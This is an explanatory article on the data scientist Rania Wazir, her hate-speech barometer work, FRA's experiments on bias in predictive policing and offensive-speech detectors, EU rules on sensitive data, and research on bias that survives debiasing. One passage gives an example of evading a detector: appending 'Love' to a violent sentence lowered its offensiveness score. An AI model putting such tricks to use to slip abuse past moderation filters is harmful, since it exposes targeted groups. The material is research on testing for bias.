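# Rania Wazir on AI bias, trustworthy AI and European AI standards

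## Rania Wazir's path from mathematics to AI standards

Rania Wazir is an Austrian mathematician and data scientist who works on bias in artificial intelligence, or systematic differences in how AI systems treat or perform for different groups of people. Wazir is co-founder and chief technology officer of leiwand.ai, a Vienna company that helps organisations build and check AI systems, and also sits on Austrian, European and international committees that write technical standards for AI. The European Union's 2024 AI Act relies on such standards to turn legal requirements into instructions engineers can follow.

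In a 2022 CV, Wazir lists a mathematics degree from Stanford (1995), with an honours thesis in statistics, and a doctorate from Brown University (2001) in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study which equations have whole-number or fractional solutions. Wazir then held research posts at Brown and the University of Turin, spent two years at the smart-card maker Austria Card, and taught at Webster Vienna Private University from 2012 to 2016. In January 2017, Wazir became a freelance data scientist, specialising in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and in monitoring social media posts. Most of the freelance work was in these areas, but some was commercial mathematics, such as optimisation algorithms for the energy sector. An early language project, an analysis of online political discourse that Wazir carried out with Swiss, French,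 Italian and German journalists, appeared in *l'Espresso* and on netzpolitik.org in May 2018.

### Counting hate speech for Amnesty

The best documented of these jobs came from Amnesty International's Italian section. Before Italy's general election of March 2018, the section had run its first *Barometro dell'odio*, or hate barometer, by hand. For 23 days, 600 activists followed 1,419 candidates on Facebook and Twitter and reported 787 offensive, racist or discriminatory statements. Federico Faloppa of the University of Reading described the weaknesses of that exercise in Amnesty International Italia's report on the next year's round, *Barometro dell'odio* (2019). Activists had graded each statement as offensive, serious or very serious, but people could interpret those grades differently. The working definition of hate speech also depended on a small number of telltale words.

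For the European Parliament election of May 2019, Amnesty changed its method. Wazir developed algorithms that collected posts by 461 candidates and users' replies over six weeks. The total came to 4.25 million items, far more than volunteers could read. People still decided which items were hateful. About 180 trained activists spent roughly 2,000 hours rating 100,000 of them one by one, and a group of experts made a final check.

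The activists judged 11.5 per cent of the items to be offensive, discriminatory or hate speech, and about 1 per cent to be hate speech. The algorithms had collected replies as well as posts, so Amnesty International Italia could compare the two. For 42 per cent of the posts on immigration, more than a fifth of the replies were offensive. The figure was 7 per cent for the large category of posts on none of the listed topics. The activists rated 21,596 posts by the candidates themselves and marked 415 as offensive or discriminatory and one as hate speech.

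Gianni Rufini, the section's director, wrote in the foreword that the results proved beyond reasonable doubt that very many candidates legitimise and stimulate violent expressions of hatred. The figures support a weaker claim, that hostile replies cluster around certain topics. In data like these, it is hard to separate the effects of the topic, the candidate's wording and the kind of follower a candidate attracts.

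leiwand.ai gives two dates for the start of Wazir's part in the project. The year is 2018 in the company's biography, *Rania Wazir, PhD*, and 2019 on its project page, *Online Hate Barometer*. Both may be right. Amnesty tried out its new software in a pilot that ran from late 2018 into January 2019, and the earlier election round had little use for a data scientist. Wazir stayed on for later editions about sexism, the pandemic and citizenship law. These were smaller affairs: the pandemic edition covered some 36,000 items from 38 public pages, as the Italian anti-racism site Cronache di ordinario razzismo reported in *Amnesty International Italia lancia il Barometro dell'odio 2021* (2021).

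### Data science for charities, and the doubt it left

Amnesty's report credits Wazir under the name "Data4Good", which was also the name of an initiative run by the Vienna Data Science Group (VDSG), a nonprofit association that promotes knowledge of data science and AI. The initiative offered data science and AI skills to charities and social enterprises, which can seldom afford them. Wazir coordinated it from February 2018 and approached more than 20 organisations. In April 2019 she helped to run a hackathon, a weekend event where volunteers build software prototypes together.

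Vienna's business agency, Wirtschaftsagentur Wien, says in its *Data4Good Technologie Report* (2020) that the VDSG was the first group in Austria to hold hackathons of this kind. The hackathons led to solutions for the nonprofit portal GrünStattGrau, the aid organisation Hilfswerk International and CiveSolutions, a social enterprise that promotes citizen participation. The report does not describe the solutions or their effects.

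In the spring of 2020, Wazir and a team of data4good volunteers supported EUvsVirus, a Europe-wide hackathon on the pandemic, with a tool for finding teams whose work might fit together. It sorted the project descriptions that teams had posted into themes using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by which words tend to occur together. Wazir lists the tool but does not say whether any teams joined forces because of it.

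A CV and a business agency's brochure are unlikely to include evaluations, so these omissions prove little. But Wazir described encountering the same gap firsthand in an interview for the podcast of MOSTLY AI, a synthetic-data company. Wazir started out wanting to bring data science and AI to civil society, but soon realised that nobody involved could measure whether the product worked or had a good effect. "How do I know that it did actually end up doing something good", Wazir asked. That question led Wazir to what people now call trustworthy AI, and then to standards, since a standard would at least give developers a specification to check a product against.

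There are two doubts here, whether a tool works and whether it does good, and the second is harder to settle. The first is a technical matter. One can compare a hate speech detector's results with the judgments of human raters and count the mistakes. The second depends on what happens in the world afterwards. For example, the barometer's seventh edition, from 2024, reported that problematic content and hate speech had increased, according to the summary in the *Database 2012-2024 on anti-Muslim hatred* from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). That doesn't show whether the barometer did any good, because nobody knows what the level would have been without it. A standard can help a great deal with the first doubt. It is less clear that it can do much about the second, beyond making developers write down what good they expected and how they would notice if it didn't happen.

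### The founding of leiwand.ai

In 2021 Wazir led a consortium that tested algorithms for bias on FRA's behalf, and became technical lead of fAIr by design, a publicly funded project on how to develop AI that does not discriminate. The lead partner in fAIr by design was winnovation, a consultancy in open innovation, which means bringing users, other firms and outside experts into the development of a product. Its founder and head is Gertraud Leimüller. That same year Wazir and Leimüller started *Trustworthy AI in Practice*, a series of workshops for users and experts from industries under particular pressure to adopt trustworthy AI. In January 2022 they set up leiwand.ai. (*Leiwand* is Viennese dialect for "great".)

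Wazir told MOSTLY AI that the company grew out of a realisation the two had shared: technical expertise is not enough to make a trustworthy AI product. Social science is also needed to understand how organisations work and how a system affects the people around it. A data scientist can measure that a system turns down more women than men, but cannot tell from the same data that the clerks who use it have stopped reading the files, or that the developers never spoke to anyone it would affect. Leimüller goes further in the company's biography, *Dr. Gertraud Leimüller*, and calls interdisciplinary co-development "a prerequisite for truly trustworthy AI".

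This conclusion is convenient for a data scientist and an innovation consultant who are going into business together. It may still be correct, but the founders' word is weak evidence for it. Cases in which the social scientists caught something the engineers had missed would be better evidence.

Wazir used the title of managing director in 2022. Leimüller now holds that title, and the AI Standards Hub's profile *Rania Wazir* and the company's own pages both list Wazir as chief technology officer. The company was active in 2026. On 3 March, Leimüller (2026) gave the talk *Vertrauenswürdige Technologie und der Mensch* ("Trustworthy Technology and People") as chief executive of both winnovation and leiwand.ai. Wazir also serves on the Austrian UNESCO commission's advisory committee on the ethics of AI.

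leiwand.ai's work has spread beyond bias testing. The company announces on its *Newsroom* page that it is part of a consortium developing an AI assistant for companies with duties under the EU's sustainability rules. The Austrian research funding agency FFG lists a project in which leiwand.ai, winnovation, the technical university TU Wien and the news agency APA set up a "KI Trust Labor" (AI trust laboratory). People from professions that use AI in education, health care, the media and manufacturing help assess the technology there.

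In the March 2026 talk, Leimüller argued that use of AI is rising while trust in it falls, especially in developed countries, and named systematic bias against women, older people and migrants among the harms that become visible only as a technology spreads. One remedy proposed in the talk was to create demand for trustworthy solutions, with quality standards and guidelines for particular industries. leiwand.ai sells help with this, and Wazir helps write the standards. Many people on standards committees work for companies with a stake in the result, but Wazir's position is still relevant when Wazir argues that firms need more testing and documentation.

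### Bias, discrimination and the AI Act

Bias, in the sense given at the beginning, can be measured. Discrimination is a legal concept, meaning less favourable treatment of people because of a legally protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, religion or sex. The two overlap only partly. A speech recognition program that makes more mistakes with one Austrian valley's dialect than with another's is biased, but the valley a person comes from is not normally a protected characteristic. A statistician can establish that a difference exists and how large it is, but a court decides whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination, and will consider more than the size of the difference.

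Wirtschaftsagentur Wien also uses an example from recruitment. Amazon tried out an AI system, at least in a test setting, that assessed job applications using historical data. The data reflected the male-dominated workforce of technology companies, and the system marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. Such a system does not need a field for the applicant's sex, because the name of the college reveals it.

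Here the bias came from the data, but it can also come from the system's goal or from how people use its results. If developers define a good applicant as one who resembles the people the company hired before, they build the old hiring pattern into the goal, and better records will not remove it. The same software can also do more harm to a woman with a low score if a recruiter rejects everyone below a cut-off without opening their files than if the recruiter treats the score as one factor among several.

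Chatbots learn from far larger collections of text, and they pick up the habits of the people who wrote it. Wazir gave MOSTLY AI an example from a chatbot other than ChatGPT. Asked to complete the analogy "Daniel is to secretary as Sue is to what?", it changed the question, making Daniel an executive and Sue the secretary. Wazir thought it a little unfair to call the system sexist because "it's trained on our data, we are biased". That is a reasonable point about blame, but developers still have a duty to check for bias, and Wazir doesn't suggest otherwise.

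Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as recruitment. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for possible biases, and keep technical documentation and logs. They must also give clear instructions to the organisations that use the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security.

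Before the Act was final, Wazir told MOSTLY AI that it "fundamentally is asking only for self-assessments", with outside certification reserved for special circumstances. If the Act works that way in practice, the provider's own tests will in most cases be the only check for bias before a system is used to judge people, so it matters a great deal what a proper test consists of.

Wazir argues that developers must test for bias in each use of a system, because the right test depends on the technology and the setting, and a system that passes in one setting may fail in another. Wazir also holds that trust needs evidence from the whole development process, starting with the choice of data, and can't be added at the end. In Wazir's view, standards should make both practicable for small firms. For StandICT.eu, a European programme that funds experts' work on standards, Wazir described a project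 that should help small and medium-sized companies produce and assess good language systems and comply more easily with the AI Act. Testing every use and documenting every stage takes money and skilled time, which small firms have least of, so without workable standards only large companies may be able to do it.

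## Testing algorithms for bias: the Fundamental Rights Agency experiments

The consortium that Wazir led for FRA studied systems used to decide where police patrol and systems that flag offensive posts. FRA designed the research, the consortium carried it out, and FRA then did further analysis and wrote the published report, *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), so the recommendations are FRA's rather than Wazir's. leiwand.ai's project page, also called *Bias in Algorithms*, names Wazir as consortium lead and lists colleagues from several fields, including Lena Müller-Kress of winnovation and the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna.

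FRA already had proof that biased algorithms could do harm. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities' algorithms had wrongly marked about 26,000 parents as benefit fraudsters, and a disproportionate number of them had an immigrant background. There were far fewer technical tests of how such bias arose. Police forces and platforms mostly use proprietary systems that outsiders cannot examine, so the consortium built its own. The researchers could then examine every part, but their figures describe purpose-built models and not any product in use.

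### Patrols that follow their own records

In the policing simulation, crimes happen in each district at a rate the researchers choose. Victims and witnesses report some of them. Patrols notice others, and they notice more where there are more patrols. Both kinds of crime enter the police records, an algorithm uses the records to predict where crime will occur, and the police send patrols there. The next records then depend partly on where the algorithm sent the patrols. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's predictions shape the data on which it is later retrained. FRA calls the loop "runaway" when it ends with all the patrols in one place regardless of the true crime rate. The main reason to use a simulation is that no real police force knows its true crime rate.

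The first experiment had two districts with equal crime. One began with 20 per cent of the patrols and the other with 80 per cent. Under a simple rule that assigned patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80 throughout.

For example, suppose 100 crimes occur in each of two districts, nobody reports any, and the whole force would notice half the crimes in a district if it patrolled only there. A fifth of the force patrols the first district and notices 10 crimes, while the rest patrol the second and notice 40. The recorded crimes are split 20/80, just like the patrols. The rule is therefore stable, but the second district keeps getting four times as many patrols as the first, even though both have the same amount of crime.

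The researchers then replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method that estimates probabilities from past records. From the same starting conditions, it sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks. When the two districts started with equal crime and equal patrols, the model still came to treat one as high-crime, though neither was, and sent every patrol there. In ten such runs, all the patrols ended up in each district five times. Some runs took 75 weeks and one took more than 400.

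The plain rule has the same fault as machine learning, which speeds it up but doesn't cause it. The fault lies in the design, and the plain rule keeps the split only because crime is equal. Suppose the first district has 120 crimes to the second's 100, and patrols start out evenly divided. The records then show 1.2 crimes in the first district for every one in the second. If the police reallocate patrols on the latest records alone, the ratio grows by the same factor each round, and after twenty rounds the first district has about 97 per cent of the patrols for 55 per cent of the crime. FRA found that the plain rule also concentrated patrols in this way once true crime differed between districts and few or no victims reported it.

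FRA identifies three sources of bias in the cycle:

- **Reporting rates.** Reports arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby, so they pull the records back towards the truth. If victims in the 20/80 example also report 20 crimes in each district, the records show 30 against 60, and the split moves to 33/67 and then to 41/59. This only helps if people in both districts report at similar rates. When reporting rates differed by more than a factor of two and true crime was nearly equal, the district with less crime got most of the patrols.
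- **Observability.** A patrol can see a street robbery but not tax fraud. When nobody reports anything, patrols can end up where crime is easiest to see, even if there is less of it.
- **The model's reaction to noise.** Naive Bayes gave too much weight to small chance differences in the records, and each new round of patrols made those differences larger.

A second simulation was closer to real predictive policing. It had 25 areas and used a model that treats crime as contagious, so one incident raises the predicted risk nearby. Most patrols went to the few areas with the highest predicted risk. The researchers gave all the areas the same true crime rate but five of them worse historical records. After a simulated year, the predicted risk had risen in those five areas and fallen in the rest.

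They also ran the model on historical records that matched the true crime rates exactly, and it still came to overestimate crime in the top areas. I think this is the most important result of the policing study, because the obvious remedy for a biased system is to clean up its old data, and this result shows that a system can still produce new distortions when that data is accurate.

The consortium tested several remedies. Higher reporting rates reduced runaway loops as long as the rates were similar across districts. Regularisation, which mathematically limits how extreme a model's predictions can become, had some success, but too tight a limit makes the predictions useless. Downsampling counts only some of the crimes that patrols find in heavily policed areas. In the 20/80 example, counting one in four of the second district's 40 crimes would make the records equal again, but to choose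 that fraction, the police would have to know how strongly their presence affects what they find. FRA recommends combining the remedies but gives no figures for how much each one helped.

No human makes decisions in these simulations. A real commander would probably notice if one of two similar districts had no patrols left, so there is good reason to doubt that any city would reach the 100 per cent result. Smaller distortions are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a 60/40 split looks plausible to someone who doesn't know the true crime rate. FRA also warns that officers may trust predictions too much or see their prejudices confirmed by them.

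The same problem can arise outside policing. A bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them, so if its credit model wrongly rejects a group, the bank gets no data that could correct the model.

### Flagging harmless sentences

Large platforms rely heavily on software to find hate speech. FRA notes that the share of hate speech on Facebook detected by the company itself, rather than reported by users, rose from 38 per cent in early 2018 to 96 per cent in early 2022. If the software is biased, human moderators will see a biased selection of posts.

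The consortium built three types of detector in each of three languages, English, German and Italian. Model 1 uses the words in a post without regard to their order. Model 2 uses word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar values. Model 3 adapts a language model already trained on large bodies of text and takes neighbouring words into account. The English and German training posts came from Twitter, and the Italian ones from Amnesty's hate barometer, Wazir's earlier project.

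To test the detectors, the researchers wrote templates such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]", filled the gaps with the names of groups, and rated each sentence as offensive or harmless. Only the name changed between versions of a sentence, so any difference in the result had to come from the name. The researchers produced over 7,300 sentences in English and about twice as many in each of the other languages, where nouns have masculine and feminine forms. The nine models made over 110,000 predictions in all.

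A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and FRA measured both:

False positive rate (FPR) = harmless sentences flagged ÷ all harmless sentences

False negative rate (FNR) = offensive sentences missed ÷ all offensive sentences

FRA compared these rates using a standard called equalised odds. A detector meets it if, for any two groups *a* and *b*:

FPR(*a*) = FPR(*b*) and FNR(*a*) = FNR(*b*)

The English models were far from meeting it. On average, they flagged 60 per cent of harmless sentences with terms linked to Muslims, 51 per cent of those with "gay" and 38 per cent of those with "Jew". The rate was very low for most other groups. False negatives showed the opposite pattern, with the models missing between 11 and 20 per cent of the offensive sentences that contained these three terms, but about half of those aimed at most other groups.

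The detectors' bias worked both for and against Muslims. A Muslim writing about their own religion is more likely to have a harmless post flagged, but a Muslim targeted by abuse gets more protection than a Buddhist would. Both differences violate equalised odds, but that criterion doesn't show which mistake is worse. That depends on what happens after a post is flagged. FRA suggests that flagging almost every post containing the word "Muslim" might be acceptable if well-trained people read each one before acting. If the software deletes posts automatically, the same error rate amounts to censorship.

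FRA also published the scores for the simplest sentence, "I am […]". Each score is a model's estimated probability that the sentence is offensive. The table gives the average score of the three models in each language, in per cent.

| Group named | English | German (masculine / feminine) | Italian (masculine / feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11 | 18 / 18 | 30 / 30 |
| Christian | 5 | 21 / 18 | 34 / 43 |
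| Jewish | 33 | 18 / 19 | 67 / 47 |
| Muslim | 72 | 23 / 21 | 78 / 90 |

With a cut-off of 50 per cent, two of the three English models would flag "I am Muslim", and none would flag "I am Christian". FRA points out that part of the gap may arise because Christian is also a first name. The averages do not show how widely the models differed. "I am Jewish" scored 9 per cent on model 1, 5 per cent on model 2 and 86 per cent on model 3.

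The German scores look much fairer, but across all the template sentences, the German version of model 2 was only slightly better than chance at telling offensive sentences from harmless ones. A detector that flagged sentences at random would satisfy equalised odds perfectly, because its error rates would be the same for every group, so equal error rates are useful only if they are also low. The German models were not fair to every group either, as model 3 flagged virtually every sentence that mentioned refugees.

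The 60 per cent figure comes from invented sentences, which are short and unlike the posts in the training data. The English models classified only 70 to 76 per cent of these sentences correctly, compared with 93 to 94 per cent of ordinary Twitter posts, so a platform using the models would not necessarily flag 60 per cent of harmless posts about Muslims. The invented sentences do show that a group's name can be enough to change the result.

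Some of this bias came from the training posts, where words such as "Muslim" often appeared in abuse. But the three models in each language differed in their bias, so the training posts can't have been the only cause. In English, the false positive rate for "Jew" rose when the researchers added word embeddings. In Italian, model 2 wrongly flagged masculine terms more often than feminine ones (63 against 55 per cent), while model 3 did the reverse (27 against 40 per cent). Developers who check only their own data can therefore miss bias that comes from components built by others, such as word embeddings.

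Reliance on single words also makes a detector easy to fool. "Kill all Europeans" scored 73 per cent on one English model, and adding the word "Love" at the end lowered the score to 45 per cent. Removing the link between group names and offence would not solve everything, because, as FRA observes, if some groups do attract more abuse, a detector trained on more neutral data could miss more of it.

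Templates can reveal only the bias that someone thought to look for. A separate test on real English posts found a kind of bias that the list of group names could not have shown. A program estimated how likely each post was to be in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. The models wrongly flagged 3.3 to 3.8 per cent of the harmless posts least likely to be in the dialect, and 5.1 to 6.2 per cent of those most likely to be in it. The increase appeared in all three models, but the program is unreliable on short texts and cannot establish who wrote them. FRA therefore does not conclude that the models were biased against Black authors.

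These models are old by 2026 standards, and their error rates are not a reliable guide to how current large language models perform. The method is still useful because anyone who can submit sentences to a system can change one word, keep the rest the same and compare the errors, without seeing the training data or code. Testing a current system may require harder sentences than "I am Muslim", such as quoted insults or jokes among members of the same group, where the right answer depends on context.

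FRA says that its research cannot settle whether such detectors are fit for purpose, because that depends on how people use them. It calls for mandatory assessments of discrimination when organisations deploy them. leiwand.ai goes further and concludes that algorithmic decision systems in general, "at least in their current state", are unsuitable for completely automated tasks. Two experiments with purpose-built models are a narrow basis for such a general conclusion, and FRA's more cautious reading fits the evidence better.

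### Using sensitive data to find bias

The template test needs no personal data, because the sentences are invented. For the question about dialect, however, a tester needs to know which authors are Black to find out whether a detector treats them worse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, and bias detection is not among its listed exceptions. In 2022 FRA thought it unclear how far testers could lawfully process such data.

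*FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing* (Pingen, 2023) lists six recommendations by the agency, one of which concerns this problem. FRA argued that organisations may need data on protected characteristics to discover discrimination, but should collect it only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and limiting who has access. FRA said Article 10(5) of the draft AI Act might provide a legal basis and asked for guidance on how to apply it.

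The Act adopted in 2024 gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, widened it to also cover organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July. The lawmakers reasoned that users can cause bias too, and that bias can do harm in systems outside the high-risk category. Their example is a scoring tool for permit applications that shuts certain groups out of public services.

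The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new Article 4a still allows the use of sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Organisations must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had pressed for the "strictly necessary" test in a joint opinion in January 2026. The European Parliament also supported the test in its negotiating position, and the final text keeps it.

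The change could matter a good deal for offensive speech detection. Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the original permission did little to help a platform compare its filter's mistakes across ethnic groups. The platform can now rely on Article 4a if it meets the conditions. But the article does not require platforms to test for bias, so it falls short of the mandatory assessments that FRA wanted. It also requires a platform to consider synthetic data first. Invented examples are enough to expose bias in how a filter treats a sentence like "I am Muslim", so the platform does not need to know anyone's religion. The case for using sensitive data is much stronger when the bias relates to how people write, since invented sentences may not capture that.

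## Fairness and transparency from the start of development

Wazir warns that correcting bias late can improve a system's test result without making the system fairer, and argues for working on fairness from the beginning. On its page *Trustworthy AI*, leiwand.ai acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a definition of trustworthy AI. The company defines it as "AI that delivers what it promises, fairly" and calls it a design choice, not a label to attach to a finished product. Data scientists like to say "In God we trust, all others must bring data", and on the same page Wazir asks people who build and deploy AI to bring data showing that their own systems deserve trust.

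Before a company can supply such data, someone has to decide what "fairly" means for the system in question.

### Repairs that hide bias

In the 2023 interview for MOSTLY AI's *Data Democratization Podcast*, Wazir described the problem with fixing bias late. Testers find one kind of bias in a language model, and developers train the model further until the test no longer detects it. But "maybe all you've done is just hidden the bias", Wazir said. As evidence, Wazir cited a paper on word embeddings, which some of the detectors in the FRA study used.

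An embedding turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers. At the time, researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed towards "he" rather than "she":

bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

Two teams had found ways to bring this number close to zero for words such as "nurse" that have no gender by definition. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took finished embeddings and removed the part of each vector that lay along the gender direction. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated the gender information in one coordinate, which users could leave out.

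Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained after the repair. They took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before it, half towards male and half towards female, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity. If the repair had removed the gender information, the clusters would have matched the original male and female groups for only about half the words. After Bolukbasi's repair they matched for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before it. For Zhao's embeddings the figure was 85.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary embeddings trained on the same text.

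The reason is that the repair changes how a word relates to "he" and "she" but barely changes how it relates to other words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each vector has a component of 0.20 in the female direction. Removing those components lowers the similarity by 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, to 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she" but still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

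Gonen and Goldberg warn that a CV-screening program could still learn to favour men from such associations, though they did not test one. They trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it guess which gender 4,000 others had formerly been associated with. It was right for 89 per cent of the words after Bolukbasi's repair and 97 per cent with Zhao's embeddings.

The paper is good evidence against relying on one narrow measure. It is weaker evidence for starting early, because Zhao's team intervened during training and their embeddings did worse on the classifier test than those repaired after training. Gonen and Goldberg still consider training the right place to intervene. They think both methods failed because they relied on the same definition of bias, and starting earlier helps little if the measure is wrong.

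### Hidden bias in language models

Wazir told MOSTLY AI that with large language models "we are still doing the same thing but on a bigger scale". *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this. It compared versions of Llama 3 with and without alignment, the further training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. When the larger model was asked outright whether "black" went with things such as guilt and weapons, alignment cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. When the model had to pair "black" and "white" with good and bad words itself, alignment raised the rate of biased pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where an unbiased model would score about 50.

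Some of the 91.4 per cent may reflect the bad connotations of the colour black in English, so alignment may not have increased racial bias as much as it appears to. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, the aligned model's score was almost the same, at 93.6 per cent. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues think the model's safety training fails to take effect when the model does not detect that race is involved. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the internal representation of the two words with one from a prompt clearly about race, and biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

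Colour can't explain the hiring results in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 did well on a standard bias test, answering "not enough info" to 98 per cent of the questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. But when asked to match two candidates to jobs, it tended to recommend the one with a Black name for secretary and the one with a white name for executive. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports a similar gap for the later GPT-4o, which showed significant bias in 1 of 12 cases when asked directly and in 11 of 12 when it made decisions as a simulated person. These experiments show that the usual tests miss bias, but not that a repair hid it, because neither compares a model before and after a repair.

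In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced group labels with cues, such as "prays five times a day" instead of "Muslim". They asked questions that a model could not answer from the text and scored the replies from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no lean towards stereotypes. For example, a model that answers 80 per cent of these questions, and picks the stereotype in three-quarters of those answers, scores 0.8 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.4. Eight models with publicly available weights averaged 0.05 with labels and 0.31 with cues.

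The three closed models did much better. With cues, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 0.03. The last two scored slightly higher with labels. Including five sample answers in the prompt cut the open models' average from 0.31 to 0.06, although bias about caste stayed at 0.23. The samples came from the same dataset, so they may have partly taught the models that "unknown" was the expected answer.

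Gonen, who co-wrote *Lipstick on a Pig*, returned to the subject in *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026). The researchers gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. When the sentence mentioned something stereotypically female, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent, although walking past a shop is not evidence of a person's gender. Across male and female stereotypes, the shift was 73 per cent as large as when the person engaged with the item, for example by shopping at the store. Standard tests would miss this effect because they attach the stereotype to the person.

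Wazir was right that a model can pass the usual tests and still stereotype people. The broader claim, that repairs merely hide bias, has weaker support. The best before-and-after comparison covers one family of models and relies on two ambiguous words, and results from the closed models show that bias from indirect cues can be small. Either way, an outside tester who doesn't know which biases the developers trained away may repeat a test the developers had already trained the model to pass.

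### Transparency, explainability and fairness

Wazir uses "transparency" to mean disclosure about the whole system: its purpose, what the developers optimised, how they tested it and the environment it works in. For the data, this includes who collected them and who paid, which people they describe, and what instructions the labellers followed. The need to record these details is a better argument for starting early than hidden bias is, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a labeller's instructions years later. Wazir was also helping to develop an international standard on such questions, ISO/IEC 12792.

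Explainability means showing which factors led to a particular output and how the system combined them. Using an analogy from physics, Wazir compared transparency to describing the experiments behind a law, and explainability to writing down the formula and deriving a result from it. Fairness also requires someone to choose what to correct. Wazir admitted to MOSTLY AI that these concepts are hard to separate and that some experts on explainability would object.

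Suppose a firm sells software that ranks applicants for technician jobs and was trained on ten years of a customer's hiring decisions. If the firm is transparent, it discloses that the software predicts whom past recruiters would have invited, that 85 per cent of the people they invited were men, and that recruiters open only the top 20 files. One woman ranks 45th and learns from an explanation that a three-year gap in employment hurt her ranking most.

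Neither disclosure settles whether the gap should count. If many of the women have gaps because they were raising children, the firm may decide to ignore gaps. It then has to test again, because part-time work could carry much the same information, just as "receptionist" did for "nurse". The firm could also publish everything without changing anything. Wazir gave MOSTLY AI the example of a developer who admits to having seen the bias but says it wasn't a priority, which is transparent but unfair.

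Wazir also said it is very hard to be fair without being transparent. A secretive firm's software might happen to treat everyone fairly, but the firm would struggle to show it. Outsiders can find some bias without documents, as in the FRA experiments with invented sentences, but only the kinds they think to look for.

Some firms object that so much information would overwhelm people. Wazir's answer is to give each person what they need. In the recruitment example, that might look like this:

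| Who | About the whole system | About one result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the hiring records came from and whom they leave out | Which details in an application act as stand-ins for sex |
| Auditor | The firm's definition of fairness, error rates for women and men, and any repairs | Explanations for a sample of rejected applicants |
| Applicant | That software ranks the files, whether a person reads them, and who audited the software | The main reasons for their own ranking |

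Wazir would tell consumers that someone has audited the system rather than give them details of the dataset. That is sensible, but it only works if the auditor is independent, because under self-assessment consumers would be trusting the firm's claims about itself.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. Wazir accepts that companies fear losing their competitive advantage if they reveal their code or even the idea behind it, and that they dislike exposing how they manage risk and quality. But documenting something does not oblige a company to publish it. A company could show its records to an auditor in confidence, which would answer most of the objection. However, if the company alone decides what each person sees, it can withhold whatever looks bad, so outside auditors need a right to see the records.

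On cost, Wazir says that much of the documentation is good practice anyway, since a developer can't build a good product on data nobody has described. Wazir also concedes that companies will probably skip the work if it takes a lot of effort and no law requires it, but gives no figures for either point. leiwand.ai also has an interest here, because it offers on *We Make AI Trustworthy* to prepare clients' systems to meet quality standards, including those that regulation requires.

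When asked for an example of openness, Wazir named Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and added that openness is easier for a non-profit. Hugging Face is a for-profit company, which helps Wazir's case a little because it shows that a business can be open. But its business depends on people sharing models, and a firm that sells a secret scoring formula would lose much more by being open.

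### The fAIr by design project

The fAIr by design project tried to turn these ideas into a procedure. It ran from April 2021 to March 2024 with eight partners, according to *fAIr by design*, the project record of the funding agency FFG. Besides winnovation and Wazir's business, the partners were TU Wien, the University of Vienna's institute for civil law, the Cultural Broadcasting Archive, the consultancy Speedinvest Heroes, the audit software maker Intact and the start-up rotable, which matches trainee doctors with hospital posts.

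In 2023 Wazir spoke of four use cases, including health, transport and text for public radio. FFG and the leiwand.ai project page, *Fair by Design*, both give the number as five. *Integrating Fairness in AI Development* (Reisinger and Wazir, 2024) describes methods that the project introduced to three development teams.

The team first asks who will use the system and whom it will affect, which Wazir says surprisingly many developers never do. It then discusses with those people what fairness means in this setting. The next steps follow the assurance case, a method from safety engineering that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the recruitment software, the broad claim might be that the ranking treats women and men fairly. A smaller claim would be that the rejection rate for suitable women is at most three percentage points higher than for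 suitable men. The evidence would be a test on past applications that independent recruiters had rated.

The team also agrees in advance who will run the test, what data it needs and what to do if the system fails. A "challenger", who need not be technical, looks for unclear points, such as who decided which applicants were "suitable". Whatever measure the team chooses, agreeing on the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to see the result first and then declare it good enough.

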